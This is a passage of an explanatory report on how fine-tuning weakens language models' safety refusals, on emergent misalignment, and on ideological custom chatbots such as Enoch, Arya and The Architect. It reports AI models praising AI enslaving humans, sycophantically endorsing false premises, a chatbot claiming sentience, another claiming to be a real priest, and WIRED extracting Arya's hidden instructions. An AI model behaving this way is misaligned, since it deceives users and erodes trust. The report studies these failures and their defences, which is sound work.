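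Wang and colleagues tracked models' weights throughout training, not just before and after. As the models trained on harmless data, their weights drifted steadily towards those of a model trained on harmful answers, but their behaviour changed late. In one run with Qwen3-8B, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1. Someone who tested this model halfway through training could have concluded that its refusals were holding up.

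#### Poor training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poorly chosen training settings cause much of the loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a harmless dataset, varying the learning rate, the number of examples per update and the number of passes through the data. The model answered 16.0% of harmful requests with ordinary settings and 4.6% with the best ones. Its score for following instructions also rose slightly, from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. On Alpaca, another harmless dataset, better settings cut the rate from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the instruction score fell from 5.0 to 4.7. Fine-tuning on a third, Orca, caused almost no loss of safety even without carefully chosen settings.

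These rates come from plainly worded requests and a judge that looks for refusal phrases. With disguised requests and a language model as judge, the best settings lowered the rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Finding good settings also takes many trial runs, which the Single Tax Society might skip if the first model already gave the answers about land that the Society wanted.

Guo and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. LoRA limits how the weights can change, and it prevented most of the damage from 100 examples. It protected Llama much less with 5,000 examples, when many small changes could add up. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that some trade-off between safety and new abilities is unavoidable, and that its size depends partly on how similar the new data is to the safety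 data. Careful training can avoid damage beyond what this trade-off requires, but it can't remove the trade-off itself.

The explanations are compatible. If refusals depend on a narrow part of the weights, large updates will probably disturb it, and some examples will affect it more than others. For someone training at home, the training settings are the easiest factor to control.

### Emergent misalignment

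Fine-tuning can make a model dangerous even if the model still refuses harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for code and the answer gave code with a security flaw and no comments or explanation. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

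The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers to a set of open-ended, innocent questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and harmful advice. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model, and close to zero for weaker ones.

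The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so programming data alone wasn't responsible. Training on the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. In those examples the assistant was helping the user instead of secretly harming them. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. This resembles the idea that a fine-tuned model imitates the kind of person who would have written its training data.

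Emergent misalignment is different from losing refusals. The models fine-tuned on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so, but didn't give hostile answers to ordinary questions. A model that rarely complies with harmful requests may therefore still have emergent misalignment, so its maker would need to test it with ordinary questions as well.

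Training data other than flawed code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite later studies in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. In their own experiments, training on number sequences alone, written by a model told to be evil, produced a weaker form. The effect also occurs in models that handle images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B on racist answers about photographs of faces. Its misalignment score on unrelated pictures rose from 1 to 71 out of 100, but only to 41 on questions without pictures.

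The medical examples matter most for doctrinal models. An alternative-health group may sincerely believe that a herb cures diabetes, but a model trained on a great deal of medical text may associate that answer with someone who wants to hurt the patient. It could equally associate the answer with a sincere believer, and then go along with other health myths without becoming malicious. The food-safety model that encouraged deluded users seems closer to the second case. Arguments for taxing land suggest bad intent much less, so emergent misalignment seems unlikely in a model fine-tuned on them.

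Most of the evidence comes from models fine-tuned on answers that another language model wrote for the experiment. In one study that Betley and colleagues describe, models fine-tuned on incorrect answers by real people also became broadly misaligned, but they often became incoherent as well. A sincere group's own writing may not have the same effect as data written to be subtly harmful.

### Defences and their costs

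Kim and colleagues compared several ways to preserve Llama 2 7B's refusals while training it on Dolly. The last column matters because a defence is worse for users if it makes the model refuse complicated but innocent requests.

| Training method | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Score on complex harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
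| Best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| LoRA | 3.7% | 44.4% | 73.3 |
| Updates checked against safety examples | 0.6% | 43.9% | 67.6 |
| Running average of the weights | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0 |

The researchers' own method, the running average, blends each new set of weights with an average of earlier ones, so that no single update moves the model far. It barely lowered Llama's score on harmless requests, but it lowered the score of one of Microsoft's Phi models from 83 to 79. None of the methods came close to solving the problem of disguised requests.

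The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the training data. In the same study, this lowered the rate from 16.0% to 4.8% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 9.8% on Alpaca, with only a slight loss in instruction following. The Single Tax Society could add some harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, to its training questions about land. But *AsFT* (2025) found that this kind of defence works only in a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers rise quickly outside it.

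Other methods constrain the updates. The version in the table checks each update against a set of safety examples and alters it if it would make the model worse at refusing. *AsFT* discourages changes to the weights in directions likely to cause harm, and reports fewer harmful answers with no loss of accuracy on the new task. Because a good average can hide some bad failures, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse. This reduced such failures more than standard methods that balance average safety against performance.

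A maker can also repair a model's safety behaviour after fine-tuning. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues' models needed only 50 safety examples to recover their refusals. General knowledge stayed about the same, but scores on a reading comprehension test fell by 11 and 13 points in two of eight cases. Nobody seems to have checked whether such a repair would also weaken a model's support for its maker's doctrine. Training on 50 refusals to help with crimes seems unlikely to change what a model says about land taxes, but it might make the model more cautious about, say, a sect's advice on fasting.

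Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt is even easier. In Roh and colleagues' audio models, a written safety instruction brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, as did leaving out the training examples that most resembled harmful requests. The instruction works only as long as the chatbot's operator keeps it in the prompt.

A maker who doesn't know that the refusals have weakened won't know to repair them. Testing the model again after fine-tuning shows whether a repair is necessary. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating the test several times and covering all the settings that users can change, such as how randomly the model chooses its words. For a small group, the main difficulty would be the effort involved. The group would need to run the same test on the original model first, since a rate of 20% might be a serious decline or no change.

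All these defences work only if whoever runs the training or the chatbot applies them. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can impose them on its customers, which may be why Fraser and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini became safer. The developer of an open-weight model can only recommend them. Someone who wants a model without refusals will ignore the advice, and a well-meaning amateur may never hear of it.

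The developer can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, so that a model has less to reveal if it later stops refusing. This doesn't require the user's cooperation, but it takes the knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as doctors or security researchers. Kim, Guo and their colleagues tested only defences that begin after pretraining, so their results don't show how well filtering works. Filtering would also do little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as encouraging a diabetic to skip insulin.

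### Testing real doctrines

The studies that found models lost refusals after fine-tuning used general instructions or professional material such as legal questions. Few studies of any kind test models tuned on a real group's doctrine. Graham and colleagues' economics models are fairly close to that case. They became more willing to give extreme political answers, but the scores for those answers don't measure whether a model would still refuse to help with a fraud.

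Fine-tuning on doctrinal data may damage safety behaviour more than fine-tuning on general instructions. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, its refusals weakened much less than when they used the datasets' original answers. This suggests that the damage comes from learning unfamiliar answers. Groups usually fine-tune a model because they disagree with its answers, so their data will almost inevitably be unfamiliar to it. Doctrinal data also tends to contain confident answers and few refusals, which may teach the model to answer whatever it is asked.

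The small amount of training, however, suggests a lower risk for the single-taxers. They have about 200 examples and would probably use LoRA, and Guo and colleagues found no loss of refusals in the standard models after LoRA training on 100. A publisher who trained on an archive of 100,000 articles would face a greater risk. Most of the experiments also used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, while a group can now rent the computing power to fine-tune far larger ones. The largest model Wang and colleagues tested, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, was less vulnerable than the 8-billion version, but its rate still ranged from 2% after the safest 1,000 examples to 29% after the riskiest.

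To test whether safety behaviour survives fine-tuning, researchers could collect the writings of several real political and religious groups and match each set with neutral text of the same length and style. They could then fine-tune several copies of a model on each set of texts and compare the copies' answers to harmful, harmless and open-ended questions with the original model's. The training would be cheap at current prices, but persuading the groups to hand over their data might be harder.

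## Custom models that people and groups have built

Several groups have trained models on their own writings and released them. They apparently have not published tests of how the training affected the models' refusals. The builders range from a publisher who reports spending about $2 million to a hobbyist whose latest model had 46 downloads in a month. Most information about these models comes from the people who made them, and it is often unclear whether they changed a model's weights or only its instructions.

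An early example, GPT-4chan, was a provocation by the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher. In 2022, he fine-tuned GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on more than three years of posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan, then let it post thousands of messages there. It reproduced the board's racism fluently, and Hugging Face soon blocked downloads. GPT-4chan wasn't a self-validating model, because Kilcher didn't present its opinions as support for his own.

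Other fringe forums followed. In early 2024, WIRED reported that 4chan had adapted a copy of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and that 8kun, the forum where the QAnon conspiracy theory flourished, was training a model on its own posts. The answers 8kun had published from its model were practically incoherent.

### Mike Adams's Neo-LLM and Enoch

In December 2023, Adams promised a free chatbot that people could run on their own computers by the end of March 2024. Respectful Insolence quotes his announcement, which described a collection of millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors. The first result was a model called Neo-LLM.

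Outside reports on Neo-LLM give few details. Tangermann, in *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, cites the Australian news site Crikey's finding that a Texan opponent of vaccines trained the model on over 100,000 Natural News articles. Its promotional videos had tens of thousands of views, but Tangermann could not say how many people had downloaded the model. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, writes in one paragraph that Adams's supporters trained the model and in another that Adams released it. Neither article describes a test of Neo-LLM's answers.

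The best evidence that Adams's team changed a model's weights is a file that anyone can download from Consumer Wellness Center's Hugging Face page, *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m*. Adams led the model's development. The centre, a nonprofit, fine-tuned Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model with 12 billion weights from the French company Mistral, to overcome what the page calls the "pro-pharma bias" of nearly all base models. At 4 bits per weight, the file is roughly 6 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops.

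The page also mentions "vector db alterations", which is confusing because vector databases are used for retrieval. But it then says the model has its specialist knowledge without retrieval, so the model does seem to be fine-tuned.

According to the centre, the training set had more than 100 million pages of scientific papers, books, articles and transcripts. That is about a thousand times the number of articles in Crikey's report, which may describe an earlier model. The larger figure is at least affordable. If a page has 500 tokens, one pass at Tinker's current price for a model with 8 billion weights would cost

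100 million × 500 = 50 billion tokens; 50,000 × $0.44 = $22,000

Adams reported spending less than $2 million over about 20 months, but no outsider can check either the spending or the number of pages.

The name Enoch came with the public launch in July 2025. A hobbyist known as etemiz later republished a version dated October 2025. In *Mistral Nemo 12B CWC Enoch 251014 GGUF*, etemiz identifies it as a fine-tune of Mistral Nemo and judges it much better than the centre's previous one. The underlying model, from July 2024, was already more than a year old.

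Adams advertised Enoch by posting sample answers on Telegram for Brighteon, his video platform. One prompt was "Explain in detail why climate change is a junk science hoax." Enoch gave nine reasons, including a plot to reduce the world's population. The prompt already assumed that climate change is a hoax, so a neutral question would have been a better test of whether Enoch endorses that belief or just agrees with its user.

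Another sample suggests that Enoch's answers at least partly follow the assumptions in the prompt. The prompt asked how the deep state "under Joe Biden" had tried to destroy Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's first national security adviser. Enoch's answer repeated both the accusation and the false date, describing a campaign by Biden's administration. Flynn actually resigned and pleaded guilty in 2017, and Trump pardoned him in 2020, before Biden took office.

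In a third sample, Enoch produced the false claim that a judge had cut the prison sentence of Trump's associate Roger Stone to 40 days of home confinement. In fact, Trump commuted the sentence. A model that answers from its weights and can't look anything up can be expected to make this kind of error. Enoch's instructions for making a rosemary tincture, by contrast, were much like an ordinary chatbot's.

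Adams presented these answers as discoveries. He wrote that Enoch "even knows the truth" about Flynn and that he had trained it on reality. In other posts for Brighteon, he said that Enoch had beaten ChatGPT on "reality-based scoring" and claimed that the CIA controls ChatGPT. A model trained on material Adams selected should easily beat ChatGPT on such scoring if he also decides what counts as reality.

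Adams's newer service, BrightAnswers.ai, may work differently. Natural News' *We Just Supercharged BrightAnswers.ai with 8,000+ Articles from Dr. Chris Martenson* (2026) describes a "research engine" with hundreds of millions of indexed pages, to which Adams had just added the archive of the website Peak Prosperity. The indexing suggests that the service retrieves pages to answer questions, in which case Adams can now add a new author's views without retraining the model.

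### Gab's Arya

Gab is a social network popular with the far right, and its founder, Andrew Torba, is a self-described Christian nationalist. In January 2024, Gab launched a set of chatbots with a default character called Arya. Torba argued that every chatbot reflects the bias of its creators, who are usually "the leftists at Big Tech".

WIRED's reporters got Arya to reveal its instructions, which told it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. Chatbots can invent instructions when asked for them, but Arya's answers on the climate and the election matched the instructions it revealed.

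Gab also offered 91 AI characters, including several left-wing figures and an Adolf Hitler character that denied the Holocaust. One left-wing character, Far-Left Helen, called Torba part of a far-right extremist movement. The range of opinions suggests that Gab mostly relied on prompts at the time, since a company is unlikely to train a separate model to criticize its founder.

It is less clear what Gab has done since then. FCAS's *Gab AI* (2025), by a group that campaigns against antisemitism, states that Gab trained the model behind its characters on posts from its own network, but also acknowledges that there is no public information about how Gab trained or fine-tuned its AI. It quotes a promotional email in which Torba described being uncensored as "a foundational feature" of Arya and called Arya the only model to test consistently in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass.

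An independent test partly supports him. In autumn 2025, researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a Pew Research Center quiz, asking each question three times. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both tests. Arya rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to answer.

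But when asked the same question more than once, Arya gave differing answers to 34 of the 80 questions. It also sometimes jumbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong". Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning. Clumsy fine-tuning could also explain the garbled text, but the researchers saw only the answers, so they couldn't rule out that Arya was a weak model with a strongly worded prompt.

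The other conservative chatbot in the test was Truth Search, from Trump's social network, Truth Social. It runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, and the only obvious change was to its sources. Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often with articles that had little to do with the question. Its answers still came out on the left in both tests. Choosing a model's sources doesn't guarantee that its answers will reflect their opinions, at least when the articles are off topic.

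Torba has been vague about how many people use Gab's chatbots. In 2024, he told WIRED that the platform was gaining 100,000 users a week. When WIRED asked for evidence, he replied, "I'm the CEO of the company and I told you the number."

Usage is better documented for Arya's account on X, which began replying to users in July 2025. FCAS counted more than 92,000 posts that tagged it within a few weeks and over 56,000 replies, which X displayed about 9 million times. One person can see many replies, so this isn't a count of readers. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had been tagged in 44 million posts since March 2025.

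### Robert Edward Grant's The Architect

Robert Edward Grant writes about sacred mathematics and has a show on the streaming service Gaia. In May 2025, while leading a tour of the Egyptian pyramids, he felt what he described as an electric shock inside the pyramid of Khafre. He couldn't sleep that night, so he uploaded ten years of his mathematical work to ChatGPT. He had already named the chatbot The Architect and spent two weeks writing a book with its help.

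In the early hours of May 12, the chatbot announced that it had become "the first AI to achieve mirror sentience". *Sir Robert Edward Grant and The Architect* (Evans, 2025) recounts what followed, drawing on an interview with Grant and his public appearances. The chatbot valued itself at $20 trillion to $50 trillion. It told Grant that he had prepared for its arrival 13,000 years earlier in Atlantis, and that he had been a high priest in a civilisation founded about 198,600 years ago.

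Grant demonstrated the chatbot to the 50 people on his tour, then shared it with his 750,000 Instagram followers and 175,000 YouTube subscribers. A podcast on which he and The Architect both answered questions got 50,000 views within a day. Some viewers wrote that they had cried, and another called the whole thing a ChatGPT cult. The claim that millions of people have talked to The Architect comes from the chatbot itself.

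The Architect is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with instructions and files. It runs on OpenAI's weights, and nothing in this account involves fine-tuning. The files probably supplied some of its vocabulary. Sycophancy is a likely cause of the rest, although OpenAI had begun withdrawing its most flattering update of GPT-4o two weeks before the night in Egypt.

Grant says The Architect reflects the spiritual level of whoever is talking to it. In his account, an unawakened person gets typical ChatGPT answers, an awakened person gets something higher, and Grant gets the most remarkable answers. This theory is very hard to disprove, because Grant can explain a sceptic's dull reply by saying the sceptic is unawakened.

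Evans was convinced that Grant sincerely believes all this. Grant told him he was shocked when the chatbot described his past life as a high priest. According to Evans, Grant was also amazed when it offered people on the tour their sacred numbers and symbols, which he hadn't programmed it to do. But a language model can easily produce such things without being programmed to. Evans adds that hundreds of other people also believe they awakened ChatGPT.

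### A ranking based on the maker's own models

The hobbyist etemiz has made a series of models called Ostrich, which are fine-tuned to give different answers about health, fasting, faith, bitcoin and gardening. The July 2026 version is the average of two earlier fine-tunes based on Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer also maintains a leaderboard that rates companies' models on how good their answers are for people.

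According to *AHA Leaderboard* (2025), the developer chooses a few "ground truth" models, gives them and a mainstream model about 1,000 questions, and has two other language models check whether the answers match. In an earlier version, *The AHA Indicator* (2025), a model gained a point for each match and lost one for each mismatch.

Etemiz trained one of the ground-truth models on posts from Nostr, a decentralised social network, and made another with friends. A third, Satoshi 7B, specialises in bitcoin. The health answers come partly from Adams's Neo models, because etemiz believes that Adams trained them on "the correct viewpoints", so a company's model scores higher the more it agrees with Adams about herbs.

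The developer also removes uncontroversial questions over time, to bring out differences of opinion. That makes sense for measuring disagreement, but it discards many questions with well-established answers. If the Single Tax Society used this method with its own model as the ground truth, a high score would mean only that a model favoured taxing land.

Etemiz is open about most of this. He calls the leaderboard somewhat subjective, promises to replace his own models if he finds better ones, and tells readers to do their own research. But he also writes that high-ranking models feel closer to the truth, and recommends them to people who want to be safe. His Ostrich model from July 2026 scored 71% on the 2026 version of the test.

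The page for etemiz's *Ostrich 27B* has a section on what the model "says about lack of proper curation". It quotes several paragraphs of complaints generated by the model that other chatbots learn from newspapers, textbooks and official reports, and give a sanitised account of the Moon landing. The developer built the model because he thought mainstream AI leaves out important knowledge, then quoted output that matched his view to support the project.

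The developer also wanted to expand his training data by having his own model, instead of an unaltered Qwen, write "contemplations" on texts he trusts. Qwen's ordinary views might have moderated some of these contemplations. A model that already reflects his outlook is less likely to moderate them, and its successors will be trained on what it writes.

### Religious assistants

Religious groups often want a chatbot to report a tradition accurately, and many use retrieval. Magisterium AI, which the technology company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism from a library of church documents and cites the passages it uses. Its builders argue that general chatbots mix the Church's teaching with other web content about it, and that a Catholic should be able to see which council or encyclical an answer is based on.

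Ansari, a free Muslim assistant started by the engineer Waleed Kadous, similarly searches the Quran and collections of hadith, the reported words and deeds of Muhammad, before it answers. Language models sometimes invent quotations, and a made-up saying of the Prophet is a serious matter for a believer. Searching these texts first makes this less likely, and the citations let readers check the quotations.

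Fidelity to a text is also much easier to test than truth. A theologian can compare an answer about baptism with the catechism without deciding whether the catechism is right. Choosing the sources is harder. Sunni and Shia Muslims accept different collections of hadith, so an assistant could quote its sources accurately and still give answers that many Muslims would reject.

Chatbots that speak as a priest or a god have caused more trouble than those that quote scripture. The persona implies that the chatbot itself has some religious authority. In 2024, the American group Catholic Answers released a virtual priest, Father Justin, who told some users that he was a real priest. The group removed his clerical title within days. In 2023, the news site Rest of World found that several Indian chatbots speaking as the god Krishna condoned killing as a matter of duty.

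### Copies of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's admirers wanted to preserve its personality, and most had no doctrine to promote. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. The company had tried to retire it the previous August but brought it back after complaints. This time #keep4o, a user campaign, demanded renewed access, an apology and the release of the model's text weights.

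Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some users were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o on their computers through OpenAI's API, which still offered the model, and using the original "to train" them.

That description seems to cover two different things. In the simpler one, a program on the user's computer sends each message to GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers. The user gets the original model, perhaps with a prompt about past conversations, but only while OpenAI keeps it available. In the other, the user fine-tunes an open-weight model on GPT-4o's answers, either from old chats or from new ones collected for training. OpenAI can't switch that model off, but it only imitates GPT-4o.

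A devoted user could probably train a model to imitate GPT-4o's tone. Ibrahim and colleagues needed only 3,667 answers to make models noticeably warmer, and the user's chat history could contain that many. Her model would probably also learn GPT-4o's readiness to agree. It wouldn't gain GPT-4o's knowledge or reasoning, although some newer open models are stronger in both anyway.

It is unclear how many people finished such a model. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users used GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez converts to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. That is a rough estimate of how many people might have missed the model, and only some of them would have tried to copy it. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing one of these copies with the original.

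### Left-wing and secular models

There are fewer documented models from the left. Rozado's LeftWingGPT was a research demonstration, and Far-Left Helen belonged to a right-wing company. Open Paws, an animal-advocacy nonprofit that has trained open models for campaigners, is probably the closest parallel to the Single Tax Society. The Chinese state may be the largest organisation to try something similar. In 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that an institute under China's internet regulator had built a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

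The doctrine in Satoshi 7B is about bitcoin rather than religion or party politics, and etemiz treats the model's answers on money as a standard for other models.

The imbalance may partly reflect what gets reported, since journalists and campaign groups search for extremist chatbots, and a model that gives mildly progressive answers about housing would probably not make the news. Progressives also have less reason to build one if the leading chatbots already share many of their views.

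### Whether mainstream models are already slanted

Adams, Torba and etemiz all justify their models by arguing that mainstream models are biased. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and classified the arguments in their answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
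|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Only one of GPT-5.5's answers gave exclusively right-leaning arguments. The model argued for higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Like DeepSeek's model, it also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Claude gave both sides in 57% of its answers and Gemini in 93%. The complaint about political slant is therefore fair for some leading models but not all. The companies have since released newer models, which could score differently.

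Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI, and xAI has intervened in its answers before. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next day a new version named low birth rates, according to Brookings. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on trans rights, matching Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention on that topic. If so, the intervention changed Grok's answers on one subject without making the model conservative in general.

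Arya's result is more surprising, because Brookings had found it the most conservative of seven chatbots only months earlier. But Brookings made the chatbots choose from a list of options, while the *Post* looked at which arguments they gave. A prompt or a light fine-tune could get a model to choose "strongly agree" and still leave it giving mostly left-leaning arguments. Gab may also have changed the underlying model between the tests, and Arya's answers were already unstable.

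The *Post*'s test also seems to have been small. All the percentages that The Decoder reports would fit a set of 30 questions, which would give Arya's 50% a margin of error of about 18 points. The Decoder writes that Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times more often than right-leaning ones. With 30 questions, 50% is 15 answers, which doesn't divide evenly by 12, so the *Post* may instead have found 12 more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones (15 against 3), which would still be a leftward lean.

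The Decoder adds that a simple left-right division can mislead, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. A balanced answer can therefore be inaccurate. This matters particularly for Adams's argument, because evidence that GPT-5.5 opposes the death penalty too readily might justify building a chatbot that gives both sides, but it isn't evidence about what vaccines contain.

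### How common these models are

Nobody seems to have counted the ideological models on Hugging Face, and a count would be difficult because makers rarely label their models as doctrinal. Adams's team describes its data as curated, and etemiz describes his models as beneficial and well aligned. Hugging Face lists 317 fine-tuned versions of the Qwen model behind the latest Ostrich, and someone would have to test each one to find out which views it expresses.

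The download figures for known examples are low. They come from Hugging Face's counters, so the makers didn't report them, and each covers a single month:

- Consumer Wellness Center's Mistral Nemo model had 734 downloads.
- The copy of Enoch that etemiz republished had 116.
- Ostrich 27B had 46.

Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one person may download a file several times and a single copy can serve thousands of people through a website. Most of Enoch's users probably reach it through Adams's sites, for which there seem to be no independent figures. Even so, the download counts are tiny next to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users.

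The chatbots with the largest documented reach drew on existing audiences. Arya's replies appeared on X, and The Architect reached Grant's followers. Neither required anyone to install a model, and it isn't clear that either involved training one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" scenario, imagined something like this in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He expected the internet to have split by now into a few large territories, each with its own AI-driven censorship and propaganda. In his story, a Christian coalition builds its own social network, email service and news aggregator, using AI models that are smaller and years behind the best.

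Kokotajlo's detail about the technology has held up well. Gab and Brighteon are separate networks with their own chatbots, and Adams's model was a small one more than a year old. Kokotajlo also expected smaller organisations to rely on larger companies' models because of the cost of building their own, as Truth Social does with Perplexity. But these chatbots are still marginal, and most people across the political spectrum use the same few general ones. Fine-tuning is also now cheap enough for a single hobbyist to create a model for his own beliefs, so many tiny territories are possible as well as a few large ones.

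### Fine-tuning and claims of confirmation

Only some of these cases involve fine-tuning, and they are not always the ones in which the maker treats the model as a witness.

| Model | Did the maker change the weights? | Does the maker cite its answers as confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Yes | No |
| Enoch | Yes, with retrieval probably added later | Yes |
| Ostrich 27B | Yes | Yes |
| Arya | Unknown; Gab certainly used prompts | Not clearly; Torba mostly advertises its politics |
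| Truth Search | Apparently not | No clear example |
| The Architect | No | Yes, as revelation |
| Magisterium AI and Ansari | Mainly retrieval | No; they cite texts |
| GPT-4o copies | Some probably did | No doctrine to confirm |

The evidence of fine-tuning is strongest for Enoch and Ostrich, because anyone can download the model files and compare them with the original models. Confirming that Arya was fine-tuned would require a disclosure from Gab. The Architect produced the grandest claims of any model in the table, and Grant created it with only an upload and a long conversation.

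Tangermann describes conspiracy theorists who use ordinary chatbots instead of customising a model. They talk to the chatbots at length until they get the answers they want, then post the transcripts on social media as "proof".

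## Whether a trained model's agreement is evidence

Posting a chatbot's answer as proof of a claim assumes that the chatbot would have answered differently if the claim were false. A model trained to affirm the claim probably wouldn't have. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

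The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is

P(model affirms the claim | claim is true) / P(model affirms the claim | claim is false)

A likelihood ratio of 4 makes the odds that a claim is true four times as high, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If training makes a model affirm a claim whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1 and its agreement gives the user no reason to change her mind.

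### One visitor's arithmetic

Suppose a visitor to the Single Tax Society's website thinks there is a 30% chance that most recessions began with land speculation. She asks the society's fine-tuned chatbot, and it says they did. She doesn't know about the fine-tuning, so she treats the chatbot as an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. Such an adviser would affirm 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so she multiplies her odds by 4, from 0.43 to 1.71, which is a probability of 63%. She then rephrases the question twice, gets the same answer and counts each reply as another adviser's opinion.

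| Times the chatbot agrees | Her belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 63% | 30% |
| 2 | 87% | 30% |
| 3 | 96% | 30% |

Her arithmetic is fine, but she has the wrong likelihood ratio. A sceptic who takes the chatbot's agreement as a sign that the claim is false makes a similar mistake, because a ratio of 1 doesn't count against a claim either.

Experiments suggest that, for many claims, a trained model is about as likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. The claims that Slocum and colleagues trained their models to believe were all false, and the models kept affirming the plausible ones when questioned. Rozado made one model that leaned right and another that leaned left, using much the same procedure for both, so the procedure's results can't reliably show which side is correct.

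The ratio also depends on what the visitor already knows. If she didn't know what the society believes, she could learn it from the chatbot's answer, and the members' opinion might be some evidence if they have studied recessions carefully. If she has already read about their beliefs on the society's home page, the chatbot's agreement gives her no further evidence.

### Choosing the conclusion first

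Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer takes money from the owner of box B, writes at the bottom of a page that box B has the diamond, and then fills in arguments above. That conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. A curious inquirer instead studies the boxes before writing anything, and the inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because it would have been different if the boxes had shown different signs.

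The maker of a custom model could work like the inquirer by choosing texts without regard to their conclusions, training the model once, and publishing the result whatever it was. Consumer Wellness Center worked more like the arguer because it set out to remove what it considered a pro-pharmaceutical bias.

Even a maker who starts out like the inquirer can lose most of the evidence by retraining. Suppose that a single training run produces a model that agrees with him 50% of the time if his claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One run that agreed would have a ratio of 2.5. But if he is willing to try ten times and publish the first model that agrees, the ratio becomes

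(1 − 0.5¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.999 / 0.893 ≈ 1.12

Readers who see only the published model can't tell how many he discarded.

### When the model disagrees

Fine-tuning doesn't always work perfectly, so a model may still show some of what it learned in pretraining. Suppose the society's chatbot affirms the society's claims 95% of the time when they are true and 90% of the time when they are false. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, which would raise the visitor's probability from 30% to 31%. Its disagreement has a ratio of 0.05/0.10, which would halve her odds and lower her probability to 18%.

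Human experts with a stake in the answer show a similar pattern. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An unfavourable report that a drug company paid for is therefore unusual, and a reader should probably take it seriously.

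A custom model's disagreement is evidence against a claim only if the model is more likely to disagree when the claim is false than when it is true. An answer that changes at random, as some of Arya's seemed to, is not evidence about the subject. A user who asks again whenever the chatbot disagrees, and keeps the answer she likes, discards the only replies that could have taught her much.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

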